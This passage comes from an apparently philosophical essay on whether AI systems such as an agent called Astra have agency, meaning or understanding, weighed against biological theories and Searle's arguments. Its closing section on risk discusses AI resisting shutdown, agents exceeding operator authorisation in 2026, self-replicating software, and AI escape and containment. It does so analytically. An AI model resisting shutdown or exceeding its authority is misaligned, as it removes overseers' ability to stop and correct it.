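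ARC Prize's two harnesses provide a rough version of this comparison. Astra scored much higher with the one that preserved its hidden reasoning, which suggests that its internal states guided its play, although the harnesses also differed in how they handled long conversations. The connection with survival is missing, because the patrol program helped Astra win but did nothing to keep it running.

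Whether Astra is open-ended depends on which kind of change we examine. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish between changing the numbers in a fixed model, changing which variables affect which, and adding new variables. Playing the game didn't change Astra's weights, but Astra added variables to its working model of the game when it wrote a program about patrols. It still could not give itself a new key to press, and winning remained the standard of success. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that they don't yet have a complete mathematics for systems that add variables, so such additions would be hard to measure even in an organism.

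Astra is not an agent by these standards. López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that a language model on its own is autonomous, since it does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply or standards of success. But they don't restrict agency to living things, and they suggest that a model could be part of a larger organisation that regenerates what it depends on. The whole organisation would then be the candidate for agency. They warn against inferring agency from complicated behaviour and point out that a factory can build robots without being autonomous, so a company that uses a model would not necessarily qualify.

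Astra is not an agent in the stricter sense, mainly because nothing it does affects whether it continues to exist. Whether to call it an agent therefore depends on the purpose. Treating it as one is safe for predicting its next move in the maze, but judging whether losing would be bad for Astra requires the stricter sense.

### Meaning and metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto tie meaning to metabolism. Hunger matters to an animal because of how its body works, whatever anyone else thinks, and they think meaning begins with such states. They call a robot without them a "tin-can" robot, however good its sensors. They draw on Mark Bickhard's theory, in which a representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism keep itself going, and incorrect if it doesn't.

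This account explains how something could be right or wrong for a bacterium with nobody there to judge it, but it works less well for human knowledge. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that every mushroom in a wood is poisonous. Her belief keeps her alive because she avoids the one that would have killed her, but it is still false. Bickhard could reply that the belief also leads her to expect illness after eating any of them, and that this expectation would fail if she ate a harmless one. But then her belief is wrong because its prediction is wrong, whether or not it helps her survive, and a machine's predictions can be wrong in the same way.

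Bishop and Nasuto don't think living tissue is enough for meaning. In an earlier project, Nasuto and colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands that moved it. The system showed no evidence of agency or understanding, which Bishop and Nasuto attribute to the lack of a whole, self-maintaining body. But they also hold that behaviour can't establish understanding, so it is unclear what the robot could have done that they would have accepted as evidence.

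The main alternative is that understanding something means having an accurate model of it and being able to use that model. In 2025, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz described three levels of such understanding in language models. At the lowest level, a language model has a concept that connects the different forms something can take. At the next, it represents facts about the world and tracks changes in them. At the highest, it has found a principle that connects the facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them. Researchers have observed this last step in small networks that learn to add as we do on a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data, then learned a general method that also worked for new sums.

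Machines can fail this standard. The network that predicted orbits did so without a usable law of gravity, so it had not found the principle behind its predictions. Researchers can test whether a network meets the standard by examining its internal workings and giving it new problems.

A defender of the metabolic view can object that no such test shows that the model means anything to the machine. This comes close to asking whether the machine is conscious, which is the main subject of Bishop and Nasuto's paper. They reply to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who decided in 2026 after long conversations with Claude that it was conscious, that fluent language is not evidence of experience. They may well be right, but a woman in dreamless sleep still understands French although she is experiencing nothing. One could answer that she understands it only because she can wake up and experience things.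 The argument then depends on whether understanding requires the capacity for experience, and facts about metabolism don't settle that.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against understanding in machines in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man matches the symbols according to the rules and passes out sensible answers without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

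Some of Searle's critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Bishop and Nasuto point out that their own view is a version of this reply, since they too attribute understanding to a whole system. Unlike most of Searle's critics, they think the system has to maintain itself as an organism does.

Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the sensors just turn light and pressure into numbers, so the program still handles only symbols. But an eye also turns light into electrical signals before the brain can use it. If such a conversion alone cut a system off from the world, it would cut us off too. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need the metabolic argument to explain why it cuts off the robot but not us.

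Searle also wrote that a computer simulation of a rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. A common answer is that simulated calculations are different. If a computer imitates a pocket calculator multiplying 12 by 13, it gets 156. Rain is falling water, and the simulation contains only numbers that stand for water. Multiplying means getting from two numbers to their product, so anything that does this reliably has multiplied. Similarly, a weather simulation produces a real forecast, which a ship's captain can use to decide whether to stay in port.

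The dispute is about whether a machine that simulates understanding actually understands. A computer that simulates a calculation actually performs it, whereas one that simulates a storm produces no wind or rain. Digestion is like the storm in this respect, and perhaps pain is too, while solving an equation or finding a route through a maze is like the calculation. Understanding may have elements of both, if it involves experience as well as the ability to explain and predict. Anticipation in Rosen's sense is like the calculation, so a machine that predicts an event and acts on the prediction is really anticipating it.

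Bishop and Nasuto reply that even a calculation depends on an observer. They give the example of an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct. They conclude that computation is a description people apply to a machine, and that a description can't make a system conscious.

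The example shows that people supply the labels "true" and "false", but the pattern of voltages doesn't depend on those labels. If the gate controls a door that opens at 5 volts, the door will open only when both inputs are at 5 volts, however people label the voltages. Bishop and Nasuto also acknowledge that the number of consistent interpretations falls as a circuit becomes more complex.

### Computation as part of a mechanism

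In the mechanistic accounts of computation held by philosophers including Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, a physical mechanism computes because of the way its parts are organised. On this view, a computational description of a brain has to match the brain's actual parts and the causal relations between them. The same requirement prevents anyone from reading an arbitrary computation into a rock. Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai's short version of this reply: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not."

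They answer that if two different machines can carry out the same computation, the machines share an abstract type, and somebody still has to decide which machines belong to it. They propose physical identity as the test instead. On their view, a simulated storm is a different physical process from a storm, so it is not a storm. Likewise, a system is conscious only if it physically is the relevant process, not if it merely models that process.

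But Bishop and Nasuto's objection applies equally to metabolism. A bacterium and an elephant have different parts and many different reactions, yet both have a metabolism, so metabolism is also a type whose members share a pattern of organisation. They allow that different physical processes could constitute consciousness in different systems, so they, like the mechanists, need a way to decide which processes qualify. Replying that a metabolism is physically real while a computation is only a description would assume what the mechanists dispute. Bishop and Nasuto also rely on the claim that no mechanism can have Rosen's closure. They regard this as proved, but people have written programs that satisfy his equations.

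They accept that an AI network could count as anticipatory, but deny that this would make it alive or conscious, because people would still have to build and maintain its predictive model. They also accept that an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious. Chrisley has suggested that computation might be a necessary part of such a system but not sufficient, as a racing car helps win a race but can't win without a driver. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car helps win the race, but its name doesn't. However, the arrangement of the car's parts also helps it win. Even on their view, then, a language model could be part of a conscious machine if other parts supplied what the model lacks.

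### What follows for risk

Jaeger calls superintelligence an "unrealistic myth" and thinks we should pay attention to the harm that today's narrow AI can do. He considers it extremely unlikely that a general AI with its own aims will escape the computing environment people set up for it. But his definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a machine that outperformed people at every task they gave it but didn't set its own goals would not qualify. Even if he is right about how to use the term, his definition doesn't limit how capable or dangerous such a machine could be.

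In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) accepts much of the same biology but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees that intelligence doesn't by itself motivate anything, and that current AI systems pursue only goals that people assign. But evolution produced agency long before intelligence, and he thinks machines could also acquire agency first if engineers built them to seek their own energy and make their own replacements. Such machines might spread like smallpox or invasive zebra mussels without being intelligent. He considers this a nearer threat than superintelligence.

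Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would prevent machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes audits of energy use to detect agency that has emerged by accident on the internet, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. He says the audits would need only a small investment. The energy standards seem to target the wrong machines, however. They would prohibit a solar-powered garden lamp, which can't reproduce, but wouldn't cover a program that copied itself from one data centre to another, because it would run on electricity that people already supply.

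It is also doubtful that this threat is the nearer one. Hintze's self-replicating language models show that software can mutate and evolve, but they ran in a box that supplied everything they needed. The robots that replace their own broken parts still need people to make the replacement parts.

A system can do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Wiener warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that such a machine might resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone turns it off, so a capable enough robot would have a reason to prevent this, even though it has no metabolism to maintain and doesn't value survival for its own sake.

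In 2026, some AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised them to do. A system can do this without agency in the biological sense, so lacking such agency doesn't make it safe. For safety, it is more useful to know what goals its training has rewarded, what it has access to, and whether anyone can stop it in time.

The biological theories suggest practical grounds for caution. An operator can replace an assigned goal by writing a new prompt. But if a robot had a stake in its own survival, as Man and Damasio proposed, and had learned to protect itself, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its assigned task.
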